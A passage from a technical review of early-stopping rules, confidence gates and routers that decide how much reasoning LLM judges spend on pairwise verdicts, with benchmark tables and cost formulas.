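The gains are less dependable when other researchers run the same rules. DEER raised accuracy in the paper that introduced it, but Li and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on Qwen3-8B, and Kim and colleagues found a drop of 1.5 points on Qwen3-32B. However, researchers who compare a new rule with older ones have more reason to tune their own, which weakens any such comparison.

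The audit by Nguyen and colleagues is more useful here because they were not promoting a rule of their own, apart from a simple vote among the existing ones. They tested ten rules on five solvers and eight benchmarks. Each solver wrote one full trace per question, and the researchers replayed it to see where each rule would have stopped. The table gives accuracy for two of the rules.

| Model | Maths and science: full | Dynasor | DEER | Hallucination: no reasoning | Full | Dynasor | DEER |
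|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 52.5% | 55.9% | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4% | 70.9% | 77.3% | 53.6% | 61.1% | 61.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2% | 51.9% | 68.6% | 52.4% | 56.9% | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1% | 59.9% | 74.0% | 58.7% | 63.5% | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 74.9% | 62.3% | 71.5% | 49.4% | 54.0% | 53.6% | 56.5% |

On mathematics and science, both rules lowered accuracy for every model, in one case by 28 points. The audit used the rules' default settings, which may have suited older models better, so tuning them might give better results. But most people would try the default settings first.

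Trained stopping methods also did badly. The researchers retrained two of them on mathematics problems, and with Qwen3.5-4B the methods scored 57.2% and 30.8% on mathematics and science, compared with 80.2% for full reasoning. These results are a reason to be cautious about the hidden-state probe. Datta and colleagues found that one general probe did about as well as separate probes for each task, but its training data included examples from every task they tested it on.

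### The nearest evidence on judges

None of these papers tested its rule on a judge choosing between two answers, so there is very little direct evidence on stopping a judge partway through its reasoning.

The closest thing is in the audit's hallucination columns, which average two benchmarks. In HaluEval, a model decides whether a chatbot's response to a user contains invented content, which is a judge's task with two possible verdicts. The other, TruthfulQA, is ordinary question answering.

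On these two benchmarks, early stopping helped one model and harmed others. DEER raised R1-Qwen3-8B from 54.0% to 56.5% but cut Qwen3.5-4B from 56.9% to 46.5%, which is worse than with no reasoning. R1-Qwen3-8B also seems to lose correct verdicts more often than the other four models. When a rule had stopped with a correct HaluEval verdict, later stops on the same trace were wrong 20.6% of the time for R1-Qwen3-8B and between 3.1% and 6.8% of the time for the others.

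Some of those losses are chance, because the model sampled each answer at random. To separate chance from real deterioration, Nguyen and colleagues picked random points in traces from other benchmarks and sampled eight answers at each. Reversals from better to worse exceeded the expected noise by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and by 3.6 points for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, so real deterioration exists but is small on average. The check didn't include HaluEval, so R1-Qwen3-8B's 20.6% hasn't been corrected for chance.

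The audit also found that most rules failed most often because they stopped before the solver had found a reliable answer. Losing a correct answer by continuing too long was a smaller problem. If judges behave the same way, the main danger of a stopping rule will be that it stops a judge before it can correct a wrong verdict.

### Why three equal verdicts mean less from a judge

Repeated agreement is strong evidence when there are many possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a solver guessing at random would give the same one three times in a row about once in a million tries. A judge choosing between A and B would do so a quarter of the time:

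$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

More readouts also make it more likely that the rule will stop the judge on a chance run of equal verdicts. A judge that tossed a coin at each readout would give three equal verdicts in a row 59% of the time within six readouts and 83% within ten. Requiring five in a row lowers the ten-readout figure to 22%.

Real readouts aren't coin tosses, but they aren't independent either. The readout at 750 tokens depends on all the text that produced the one at 500. Suppose each verdict has a 70% chance of being right. If three readouts were independent and agreed, the shared verdict would be right with probability:

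$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 0.93$$

If the second and third readouts repeated the first, the probability would still be 0.7. The true probability lies somewhere in between, and it is nearer 0.7 when the checkpoints are closer together, because less new reasoning separates them. Three verdicts taken 50 tokens apart may be little more reliable than one.

Very early readouts are another problem, because a judge may spend its first hundred tokens or more restating the task. Verdicts read out at that stage are effectively quick verdicts. Ignoring all readouts before 750 tokens would give the correct verdict on both example traces, stopping the first at 1,250 tokens and the second at 1,500. But two traces are too few to set the minimum length, which has to come from many labelled items.

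The wording of a reasoning trace can be a sign that a verdict is less settled than it looks. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) scored each line of 6,000 traces from a solver working on AIME problems for how strongly it retracted or redid earlier work. An isolated early correction was common in traces that ended correctly. Traces that ended wrong had more clusters of corrections (about 3.9 per trace on the 2024 problems, compared with 1.2 for correct traces), and more of them came late. A judge's operator could try not stopping the judge early during such a cluster, even if the last three verdicts agree.

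### Swapping the answers as a further condition

A verdict can also be stable because the judge is biased. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, it may choose that answer with high confidence at every checkpoint, and every rule above will accept the verdict. More readouts from the same trace can't reveal the bias, because the answers stay in the same order.

The remedy is to judge the pair again with the answers swapped. The program starts a second trace, applies the same stopping rule, and accepts the result only if both verdicts are for the same underlying answer. It can't reuse the first trace because that text refers to the answers by their old letters.

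Suppose that a judge settles 800 of 1,000 pairs on their content and gets 720 of them right in either order. On the other 200, it settles on whichever answer comes first, which is correct half the time. With one trace per pair, the rule accepts all 1,000 verdicts, of which 820 are right. If the judge also sees each pair in the swapped order, the rule accepts only the 800 consistent pairs, of which 90% are right, and flags the 200 that depend on order. It still accepts the 80 pairs that the judge gets wrong in both orders. Swapping detects a preference for a position but not other biases, such as a preference for the longer answer, because the same answer is longer in either order.

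The cost depends on what the operator was doing before. Suppose an early stop comes 40% of the way through a full trace on average, and both traces continue to the end for the flagged pairs:

$$2 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 2 \times 0.6 = 1.04$$

The total is slightly more than one full trace per pair, so the swap cancels the savings from early stopping. However, an operator who already runs every pair in both orders generates two full traces per pair, and would cut that number almost in half. The operator would still need to measure whether full reasoning resolves the flagged pairs correctly, because a judge can favour the first answer even after a long trace.

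When a judge marks a single answer as correct or incorrect, there is no order to swap. The nearest equivalent is to ask whether the answer is wrong instead of whether it is right, which would expose a habit of saying "yes".

### What the readouts cost

Stopping early reduces total compute only if it saves more than all the readouts use, including those on traces that never stop early. A readout can take little compute on the operator's own hardware, because the software keeps its calculations for the text already processed and each readout adds only the closing marker, a short request and the verdict. In TRACE, readouts accounted for 2.2% of the tokens on average.

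Hosted models can make the same rule far more expensive. Suppose the question and the two answers take 3,000 tokens, and each readout is a separate call that sends the prompt and the trace so far. Stopping at 1,000 tokens after four readouts means sending:

$$3{,}250 + 3{,}500 + 3{,}750 + 4{,}000 = 14{,}500 \text{ tokens}$$

In the first example trace, this would save 500 tokens of reasoning. If an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, the readouts would cost as much as 2,900 output tokens, nearly six times the saving. If the provider discounts recently processed text by 90%, they would cost as much as about 290 output tokens, and the rule would save a little money.

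Even this requires the provider to show the full reasoning as it is written and let the user interrupt it. Otherwise, the operator has to rely on effort settings or a maximum length. DEER and TRACE also need token probabilities for the provisional verdict, and the hidden-state probe and Settle need the model's weights.

Generating fewer tokens doesn't always shorten the wait. Brown and colleagues timed 100 mathematics problems on one graphics processor, handling 32 at once. Full reasoning took 324 seconds. Settle took 302, a saving of only 7%, and DEER took 521 because its repeated interruptions slowed it down. With one problem at a time, Settle cut the typical response time by 42%.

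Checking less often reduces the overhead but delays the stop. When Kim and colleagues asked for the solver's confidence every 100 tokens on AIME problems, they interrupted each trace about 91 times, and the traces averaged 10,900 tokens. Checking every 1,000 tokens reduced the interruptions to 12 per trace but raised the average length to 12,200 tokens. Accuracy was 74.4% with the frequent checks and 77.8% with the rare ones. This difference of one problem in thirty is too small to rely on, though more checks give a rule more chances to stop by accident.

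### Reasoning that continues after the stop

As with a hard token limit, closing the trace doesn't always end the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues searched the text after forced stops for new thinking markers and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". By this measure, Qwen3.5-4B kept reasoning nearly half the time when stopped early, while gpt-oss-20b almost never did. Stopping later didn't reliably help, because Qwen3.5-4B's rate rose again towards the end of its traces. These rates are approximate, since the word search will have caught some harmless phrases.

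For a judge, this can change the verdict as well as the cost. If the rule stops the trace because the judge has settled on A, the judge may still write "A", reconsider, and finish with B. A program that reads the last letter would then record B. Restricting the output to a single verdict token prevents this. If the operator also wants an explanation, the program should record the verdict first and flag any explanation that contradicts it.

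Stopping early can also leave a correct answer without enough support. In the audit, another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored how well the remaining reasoning justified the answer on a scale from 10 to 100. The table shows how much lower the scores for correct answers were with DEER, which generally did the least damage, than with full reasoning.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | Coding | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA |
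|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 18.9 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.6 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.5 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 27.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 5.6 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 23.5 |

These scores come from an AI judge, which may make errors, and full reasoning wasn't always well supported either. Still, the direction is hardly surprising, since a shorter trace contains fewer of the steps needed to check the answer. The missing steps matter little if the operator uses only the verdict, for example to compute a benchmark score. But if people review the judge's reasons or use them to correct the model being judged, the operator should score the explanations separately or let the judge finish.

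### Trying several rules on the same traces

The audit's replay method also works for judges and avoids a separate run for each rule. The operator lets the judge finish every labelled item once, saves the traces, and collects a verdict and its probability at every checkpoint. A script can then find where a rule of three, a rule of five, DEER or TRACE would have stopped. Because these rules don't alter the reasoning before the stop, the replay gives the same decisions as a live run on the same trace.

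For each rule, the script should count the harmful flips it prevented, the corrective flips it blocked and all the tokens it used, including readouts. A combined efficiency score can hide a loss of accuracy. The audit's own score multiplies the share of the possible accuracy gain that a rule achieves by its token efficiency. On mathematics and science with gpt-oss-20b, DEER scored 0.381 and a more cautious rule scored 0.191, although the cautious rule kept the full 82.4% accuracy and DEER's accuracy fell to 77.3%. An operator who had set a margin of 2 points for lost accuracy would have to reject DEER there, however many tokens it saved.

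## Reasoning further only when a quick verdict is uncertain

A stopping rule can shorten a reasoning trace, but the judge still starts one for every item. A confidence gate skips the trace when the judge's confidence in its quick verdict appears high.

### How the gate works and what it costs

For a judge that chooses between A and B, the procedure is short:

1. The program asks for a single letter and reads the probabilities of A and B.
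2. It treats the larger probability as the judge's confidence.
3. If the confidence reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, the program returns the quick verdict.
4. If not, it escalates the item. The same judge reasons at length, or a stronger judge takes over, and the new verdict replaces the old one.

Suppose the judge in the factor-of-7 comparison prefers the wrong answer, B, with a probability of 0.62. The gate escalates the item to further reasoning, which can correct the verdict. If the probability were 0.97, the gate would return B without further reasoning.

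Let $a$ be the share of items the gate accepts, $q_{\text{acc}}$ the accuracy of quick verdicts on those items, and $r_{\text{esc}}$ the accuracy of reasoned verdicts on the escalated ones. A quick verdict costs $c_q$, and reasoning about an escalated item costs $c_r$ on average. Then:

$$\text{Accuracy} = a\,q_{\text{acc}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{esc}}, \qquad \text{Cost} = c_q + (1-a)\,c_r$$

Every item incurs the cost of a quick verdict, including those that go on to reasoning. Suppose the gate accepts 60% of items at 95% accuracy and escalates 40%, which the reasoning judge gets right 80% of the time. If a quick verdict costs 1 and reasoning costs 10:

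$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.80 = 0.89, \qquad 1 + 0.4 \times 10 = 5$$

The gate is 89% accurate at an average cost of 5, half the cost of reasoning about everything. Whether 89% is a good result depends on two figures that the formula leaves out, the accuracy of quick verdicts on the escalated items ($q_{\text{esc}}$) and of reasoned verdicts on the accepted ones ($r_{\text{acc}}$):

$$\text{Gate} - \text{never reasoning} = (1-a)(r_{\text{esc}} - q_{\text{esc}})$$

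$$\text{Gate} - \text{always reasoning} = a\,(q_{\text{acc}} - r_{\text{acc}})$$

Escalation adds 6 points if quick verdicts would have been right on 65% of the escalated items, but if they would have been right on 80%, it adds nothing and makes judging five times as expensive. Always reasoning would score 90.2%, slightly better than the gate, if reasoning were right on 97% of the accepted items. It would score only 87.8% if reasoning spoiled some of those verdicts and were right on 93%.

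### One model trained for both kinds of verdict

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* builds the mechanism that decides whether to reason further into a single judge. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 20,000 comparisons in two stages.

The first stage trains the quick verdict. The model has to answer A or B with its first token, and training minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(p(z^*) - p(\bar{z}^*)\big) - \lambda \log(p_A + p_B)$$

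Here $z^*$ is the correct letter, $\bar{z}^*$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The first term favours the correct letter over the wrong one. The second moves probability away from every token other than A and B.

The second stage trains the reasoned verdict with reinforcement learning. Adding "tie" to the prompt signals that the model should reason before it decides. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for output in the wrong format. This stage hardly changed the accuracy of the quick verdicts. Without the first stage, the 4-billion-parameter model often failed to reach a verdict on JudgeBench and scored 55.1% instead of 69.4%.

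In use, the model always gives the quick verdict first, and the program computes two confidence scores:

$$C^I = |p_A - p_B|, \qquad C^T = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top-}k} -\log p(x)$$

$C^I$ measures how strongly the model prefers one letter. $C^T$ is computed from the $k = 20$ most likely tokens other than A and B, and it falls when they receive more probability, which suggests that the model isn't ready to answer with either letter. The program adds "tie" and starts the reasoning only if both scores are below their thresholds. Each threshold is the average score on training items where the quick verdict was right. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the threshold is 15.108 for $C^T$ and 0.642 for $C^I$, which corresponds to a split of about 82% to 18% between the letters.

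The published savings don't fit this rule well. A gate that escalates an item only when both scores are low should escalate no more items than a gate using either score alone with the same threshold, so it should save at least as many tokens. The paper reports the opposite for both models on all three benchmarks. On RewardBench, the larger model saved 39.1% of its tokens with both scores, 57.7% with $C^I$ alone and 42.9% with $C^T$ alone. Perhaps the single-score gates used different thresholds, or the software escalated items when either score was low. An operator copying the method should test both escalating when both scores are low and escalating when either is.

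The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with the same thresholds on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Quick verdicts only | Always reasoning | Gate | Accepted without reasoning | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 46.4% | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 8.4% | 6.2% |

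The gate was almost exactly as accurate as reasoning every time. Its lead on JudgeBench was about 4 verdicts out of 700, too few to show that it is better there. Like token use, the average wait fell much more on RewardBench (44%) than on JudgeBench (less than 10%).

### Why harder items save less

The tokens saved depend on how many items the gate accepts and on how long the judge would have reasoned about them:

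$$\text{Saving} \approx a \times \frac{\text{mean trace on accepted items}}{\text{mean trace on all items}}$$

The judge's first impression is less decisive on harder items, so fewer quick verdicts reach the threshold. The items whose quick verdicts are accepted also tend to be ones on which the judge would have reasoned less than usual. In these results, their traces would have been roughly 60% to 90% as long as the average.

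The savings depend on how difficult the particular judge finds a pair. RM-Bench sorts its pairs into easy, normal and hard according to whether the writing style favours the right answer, and the savings were 25.1% on easy pairs, 18.6% on normal ones and 23.3% on hard ones. This judge didn't find the "hard" pairs any harder, so the savings didn't fall steadily. Its quick verdicts were right on 81.5% of the hard pairs and 79.4% of the easy ones. The savings varied much more by subject, with 54.2% on safety and 13.7% on mathematics.

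### A gate that gives up more accuracy

Other gates lose more of the benefit of reasoning. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to give an initial verdict, reflect on it if uncertain, and then give a final one. To keep the judge from learning to simply defend its first choice when reflecting, they used every training item twice, once with A forced as the initial verdict and once with B.

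Their gate measures confidence by the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$c = \left|\log \frac{p_A}{p_B}\right|$$

The usual threshold of 5 requires the judge to prefer one letter by about 148 to 1, a probability of 99.3%. Even so, the gate scored 0.4 points lower than always reflecting on RewardBench, 2.3 lower on RM-Bench and 2.5 lower on JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, reflecting on every item added 6.4 points to the score of the quick verdicts, while the gate added only 3.9.

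When the probabilities of A and B sum to one, this ratio, the difference $C^I$ and the larger probability all rank items in the same order and differ only in scale, so switching from one formula to another can't improve a gate. An operator also can't copy a threshold from another judge. Zhu and colleagues required far more confidence than *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* did and still lost more accuracy, although the comparison is inexact because *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* also uses a second score.

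### Escalating to a different judge

The second verdict can also come from another model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which outputs only a preference score and no text, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

They argue that uncertainty has two sources and that only one justifies escalation. A probability near 50% may mean that people themselves disagree about which answer is better, and a stronger judge can't settle that. It may also mean that the comparison is unlike anything in the reward model's training data, in which case a stronger judge probably knows better. Their score measures the unfamiliarity alone:

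$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

The vector $\phi$ is the model's internal summary of the comparison, and $\lambda$ sets the scale. The matrix $\Sigma$ has large values in directions that the training data covered poorly, so $u$ rises as comparisons become less familiar.

Sending any items to a stronger judge should raise accuracy, so Xu and colleagues compared their gate with random selection. On RM-Bench, the reward model scored 68.0% alone and DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.1%. Escalating the 44% of pairs with the highest uncertainty $u$ gave 81.9%, while escalating the same number at random gave 77.1%. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs, but the gate still did better for the time spent. On RewardBench, the gate reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random selection took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%. These comparisons support using a gate, but they don't show that $u$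 works better than the plain label probability.

### Jev as the first judge

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of a gate for judges. The test used the decision model Jev for quick verdicts and sent uncertain items to GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model run at low effort, which judged them without seeing Jev's verdict. In a timing test, 1,000 judgments cost about 4 cents with Jev and $12.18 with Astra.

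Jev judged every pair in both orders. If $p_1(x, y)$ is the probability it gives to the first answer when $x$ comes before $y$, the combined probability of A is:

$$\bar{p}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_1(A,B) + 1 - p_1(B,A)\big]$$

The researchers fixed the rule for choosing a threshold before they looked at any results on the held-out pairs. The rule was to take the lowest threshold that kept the gate's accuracy within two points of Astra's on 96 other pairs. This gave a threshold of 0.9, which they applied unchanged to 1,610 held-out pairs.

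| Held-out pairs | Jev alone | Gate | Astra alone | Escalated | Fee, as a share of Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |

Overall, the gate was 0.9 points more accurate than Astra (95% interval 0.2 to 1.7) and cost 41% as much. Escalated pairs made up 31.5% of the total and Jev's calls cost almost nothing, so an escalated pair must have cost about 30% more to judge with Astra than an average pair. Operators should therefore estimate $c_r$ from escalated items, because an average over all items would underestimate the gate's cost.

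The gate can beat the stronger judge because the two judges make different mistakes. Across all 1,500 RewardBench pairs, Jev was right on 60 that Astra missed, and Astra was right on 54 that Jev missed. Since Jev's errors were mostly low-confidence verdicts, the gate could keep many of Jev's 60 correct verdicts and fix many of its 54 errors. However, part of the gate's advantage may come from wrong labels. A member of the research team reviewed 29 RewardBench disagreements without seeing the labels or which judge gave which verdict, and sided with Astra on 17 and with Jev on 5.

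Li and colleagues also ran the gate live on 510 of the pairs they had already analysed. It scored 92.5%, compared with 93.1% for Astra alone, and cost 57% as much. The median wait fell from 2.10 seconds to 0.27. Escalated pairs took 2.50 seconds, longer than with Astra alone, because both judges had to run.

A second live test used 570 new pairs on which Jev was weak. Most came from PPE, a benchmark that pairs a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and the rest from a part of JudgeBench that the researchers hadn't used. They wrote down the whole procedure before making any calls. They set the thresholds at 0.95 and 0.99 by applying a more cautious rule to 100 labelled pairs from each source.

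| | Accuracy | Escalated | Fee, as a share of Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 76.1% | – | – |
| Gate, thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |
| Gate, threshold of 0.9 | 89.6% | 59.8% | 61.9% |
| Astra alone | 90.2% | – | 100% |

The gate matched Astra's accuracy, but it cut the fee by only a quarter and barely reduced the median wait, from 1.91 seconds to 1.87. An operator should hope for about this much on hard items, because saving much more would have meant accepting many of Jev's mistakes.

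### Polished wrong answers and prose without a reference

A gate works only if the first judge is less confident when it is wrong. One way to measure this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing correct verdicts from wrong ones.

Elaborate writing misled Jev much more than Astra. On RM-Bench pairs whose two answers had the same style, Jev's AUROC was 0.84 and its single-call accuracy was 85.4%. On pairs where the wrong answer was written more elaborately, these fell to 0.76 and 76.6%, while Astra's accuracy fell by less than 2 points. When its confidence was at least 0.9, Jev was wrong on 7.9% of these pairs, compared with 1.5% of the pairs where style favoured the right answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the gate would have scored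 89.1% against Astra's 90.1%. A threshold of 0.99 would have matched Astra's accuracy but escalated 76% of the pairs.

The gate failed on general prose without a reference. On 200 responses that people had checked for invented content, Jev agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, while its average confidence was 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.498, so no threshold could usefully separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Escalation wouldn't have helped much, since GPT-5.4 agreed with only 56.0% of the labels. An operator judging such items needs to give the judge something to check against, such as source documents, before adjusting the gate.

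### Errors that escalation can't fix

A gate never escalates a confident wrong verdict. Even if the second judge were perfect, the accuracy could be no higher than:

$$1 - a\,(1 - q_{\text{acc}})$$

In the worked example, this limit is 97%, because 5% of the accepted 60% are wrong. The operator can raise the limit only by accepting fewer items or improving the quick verdicts.

Longer reasoning may repeat a quick judge's confident errors, so those errors aren't always a reason to escalate more. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* counted 214 wrong verdicts among the 5,687 that its gate accepted, and reasoning would have corrected only 64 of them. Li and colleagues describe a similar finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that three low-priced judges repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. Astra shared fewer of Jev's errors and was right on 60 of the 75 JudgeBench pairs that Jev got wrong.

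The escalated items are the other weak point, since accuracy on them improves only if reasoning corrects more verdicts than it spoils. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, reasoning corrected 180 of the judge's 700 quick verdicts on JudgeBench but spoiled 127 others. The gate escalated more than 90% of these items, so it could prevent very few of the 127 errors.

The RM-Bench figures allow a rough estimate of how many harmful flips this gate prevents. Reasoning produced 952 corrective flips and 331 harmful ones across 7,962 verdicts. The gate blocked 46 of the corrective flips and ended up 0.34 points, or about 27 verdicts, less accurate than always reasoning, so it must have prevented only about 19 of the harmful flips. Most harmful flips happened when the quick verdict was correct but uncertain, and the gate sends uncertain items on to reasoning. Although some of these flips were probably chance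 differences between runs, this kind of gate still mostly saves money. Protecting correct verdicts on the items it sends on takes another control, such as a cap or a stopping rule.

Before using a gate, an operator should compare the quick and reasoned verdicts on labelled items that fall below the threshold. If the reasoned verdicts are no better on those items, it makes more sense to keep the quick ones or escalate to a different judge.

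### Choosing a confidence signal

The best signal depends partly on what access the operator has to the judge.

| Signal | What it requires | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | Token probabilities, or a decision model that returns them | None |
| Stated confidence | Any judge that can write a number | A few tokens |
| Agreement across answer orders | Any judge that compares two answers | A second quick verdict |
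| Internal activations | The model's weights and labelled verdicts | Very little once set up |

Stated confidence can rank verdicts well even if the numbers are too high. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Jev's confidence was a label probability, while the other language models wrote theirs out. Astra's stated confidence separated right from wrong verdicts slightly better than Jev's probabilities on RewardBench (an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.88) and much better on JudgeBench (0.91 against 0.75). But confidence was at least 0.9 for 41% of Astra's RewardBench errors and 53% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, compared with 21% of Jev's. Accepting verdicts at a threshold of 0.9 would therefore let through a larger share of Astra's and Gemini's errors than of Jev's. The judges differ in many other ways, so the results don't show that either kind of signal is better in general.

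A poor confidence signal can cancel the savings from a cheap judge. When GPT-4.1 mini replaced Jev as the first judge and stated its confidence, the gate stayed within a point of Astra's accuracy on JudgeBench by accepting only 8.1% of the first judge's verdicts, compared with 35.2% for Jev. This cost 98.3% as much as using Astra for every pair.

Judging a pair in both orders helps most when a judge is overconfident. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first but only 0.40 when it comes second. The average is 0.675, so the gate escalates a pair that it would have accepted after one call. Averaging the orders raised the AUROC of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.82 to 0.91 and that of Qwen3.5-27B from 0.69 to 0.83. It did not improve Jev's AUROC, because Jev was usually already unsure about the pairs where its verdict changed with the order. Its confidence in the first call was below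 0.9 on 92 of those 95 pairs. An operator can test a judge on a few hundred pairs and skip the second call if it behaves like Jev.

Internal activations may be better than any output the judge gives. Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, took verified verdicts from a judge and separated them by the label the judge had chosen. For each label $c$, they subtracted the average activation $h$ behind wrong verdicts from the average behind right ones:

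$$v_c = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{verdict } c, \text{ right}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{verdict } c, \text{ wrong}]$$

The score for a new verdict is the cosine similarity between its activation and $v_c$, which is high when the activation resembles those behind correct verdicts. Separating the labels matters because a judge may be wrong more often when it says A than when it says B, and the score could then simply detect which letter the judge had chosen. With judges of 8 and 14 billion parameters on two tasks, the score distinguished right from wrong verdicts better than stated confidence or the model's own probabilities did. The researchers used the score to decide which examples to emphasize when retraining the judge, so an operator would have to test it before using it in a gate.

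## Training a router to decide which items get reasoning

A router decides whether the judge should reason about an item after reading only the question and both answers, so it can act before the judge gives the quick verdict that a confidence gate needs.

A gate needs two verdicts on every escalated item, but a router decides before the judge runs, so it needs only one. This saves very few tokens when the quick verdict is a single letter, as in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, and more when the judge writes a short explanation first. The router can't use the judge's confidence, so it has to predict from the text alone whether reasoning would help. Researchers therefore train it on items where they already know how both kinds of verdict turned out. The operator sets an average token use instead of the same limit for every item, and the router assigns reasoning where it seems most likely to help.

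The most developed router for judges is RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing), which Zhang and colleagues built after comparing judges with reasoning on and off. An unrelated method from the same conference, also called RACER, picks a small group of models to answer each question.

### Where reasoning paid

The comparison used Qwen3 judges of three sizes on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 is newer and includes tests of factual errors, precise instructions and staying on topic. The two modes had nearly identical prompts and the same sampling temperature.

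The gains in mathematics and coding were the most cost-effective as well as the largest. On safety and knowledge, reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The overall figures show how much the price of reasoning can vary, even within one model family:

| Judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Tokens with reasoning, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19.1 |
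| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6.4 |

A router can improve accuracy only on items where one mode is right and the other is wrong. Larger judges had fewer of these items because their quick verdicts were already better.

Zhang and colleagues also read individual cases and found three patterns. Reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, as on the factor-of-7 item. It was redundant when the right choice was obvious from the text. In one such case, one short answer attributed Mars's red color to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, and the judge spotted the error both with and without reasoning.

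In the third pattern, reasoning made the verdict worse by widening the evaluation. One multiple-choice question was about testing vibration sense with a tuning fork. Without reasoning, the judge chose Assistant B, which had answered option D, and this verdict matched the benchmark's label. With reasoning, the judge decided that the answer was option I, criticized B for not explaining why a 128 Hz fork is better than a 256 Hz one, and chose A.

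Zhang and colleagues blame irrelevant considerations, and the complaint about the fork is one. But the judge also seems to have misread which option the question called for, which is a mistake about the subject. The judge was hardly better informed in its quick verdict, since it praised B for being detailed and committing to one answer. A router that learns to skip reasoning on items like this may be detecting items where the judge doesn't know enough for reasoning to help.

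### Buying reasoning under an average budget

For each training item $i$, let $q_i$ be 1 if the quick verdict is correct and 0 if not, and let $r_i$ be the same for the reasoned verdict. A quick verdict costs 1, and a reasoned one costs $k_i$. The router chooses reasoning with probability $\pi_i$. Its task is to maximize average correctness while keeping the average cost within a budget $C$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(1-\pi_i)\,q_i + \pi_i\,r_i\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(1-\pi_i) + \pi_i k_i\big] \le C$$

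Single items may cost far more than $C$, as long as cheaper ones make up for them.

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to put a price on cost. This price is the multiplier, $\lambda$. Reasoning is worth buying on an item if the gain in correctness exceeds the price of the extra tokens:

$$r_i - q_i > \lambda\,(k_i - 1)$$

After training, the router doesn't have $q_i$ or $r_i$, so it has to estimate the expected gain from the text. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.05, and a reasoned verdict uses 6 units of compute where a direct one uses 1. Reasoning is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than $0.05 \times 5 = 0.25$. A rise from 0.5 to 0.9 is enough, but a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 is not. If reasoning would lower the chance, the router should skip it however little compute it uses, so routing can prevent harmful flips as well as save tokens.

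Training finds the right price by trial and adjustment. After each update of the router, the program compares the average cost $\bar{c}$ with the budget:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{c} - C - \beta\lambda)\big)$$

If the router exceeds its budget, the penalty $\lambda$ rises and fewer items qualify for reasoning. If it stays under budget, $\lambda$ falls, reaching zero when the budget is too loose to matter. The step size $\eta$ was 0.001, so average usage of 5 against a budget of 4 would raise $\lambda$ from 0.05 to about 0.051, and training repeats this step many times. The term $\beta\lambda$ pulls $\lambda$ slightly towards zero. The same $\beta$, set to 0.005, rewards the router for keeping some randomness in its choices. Removing it lowered the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 85.5% to 85.2% at a budget of 2 and made almost no difference at larger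 budgets.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this problem has a single best solution and that the updates converge on it. The proof assumes that any blend of two allowed routers is also allowed. The small neural network they trained doesn't satisfy this assumption, but they argue the result still holds to within an approximation error.

### Preparing for different data

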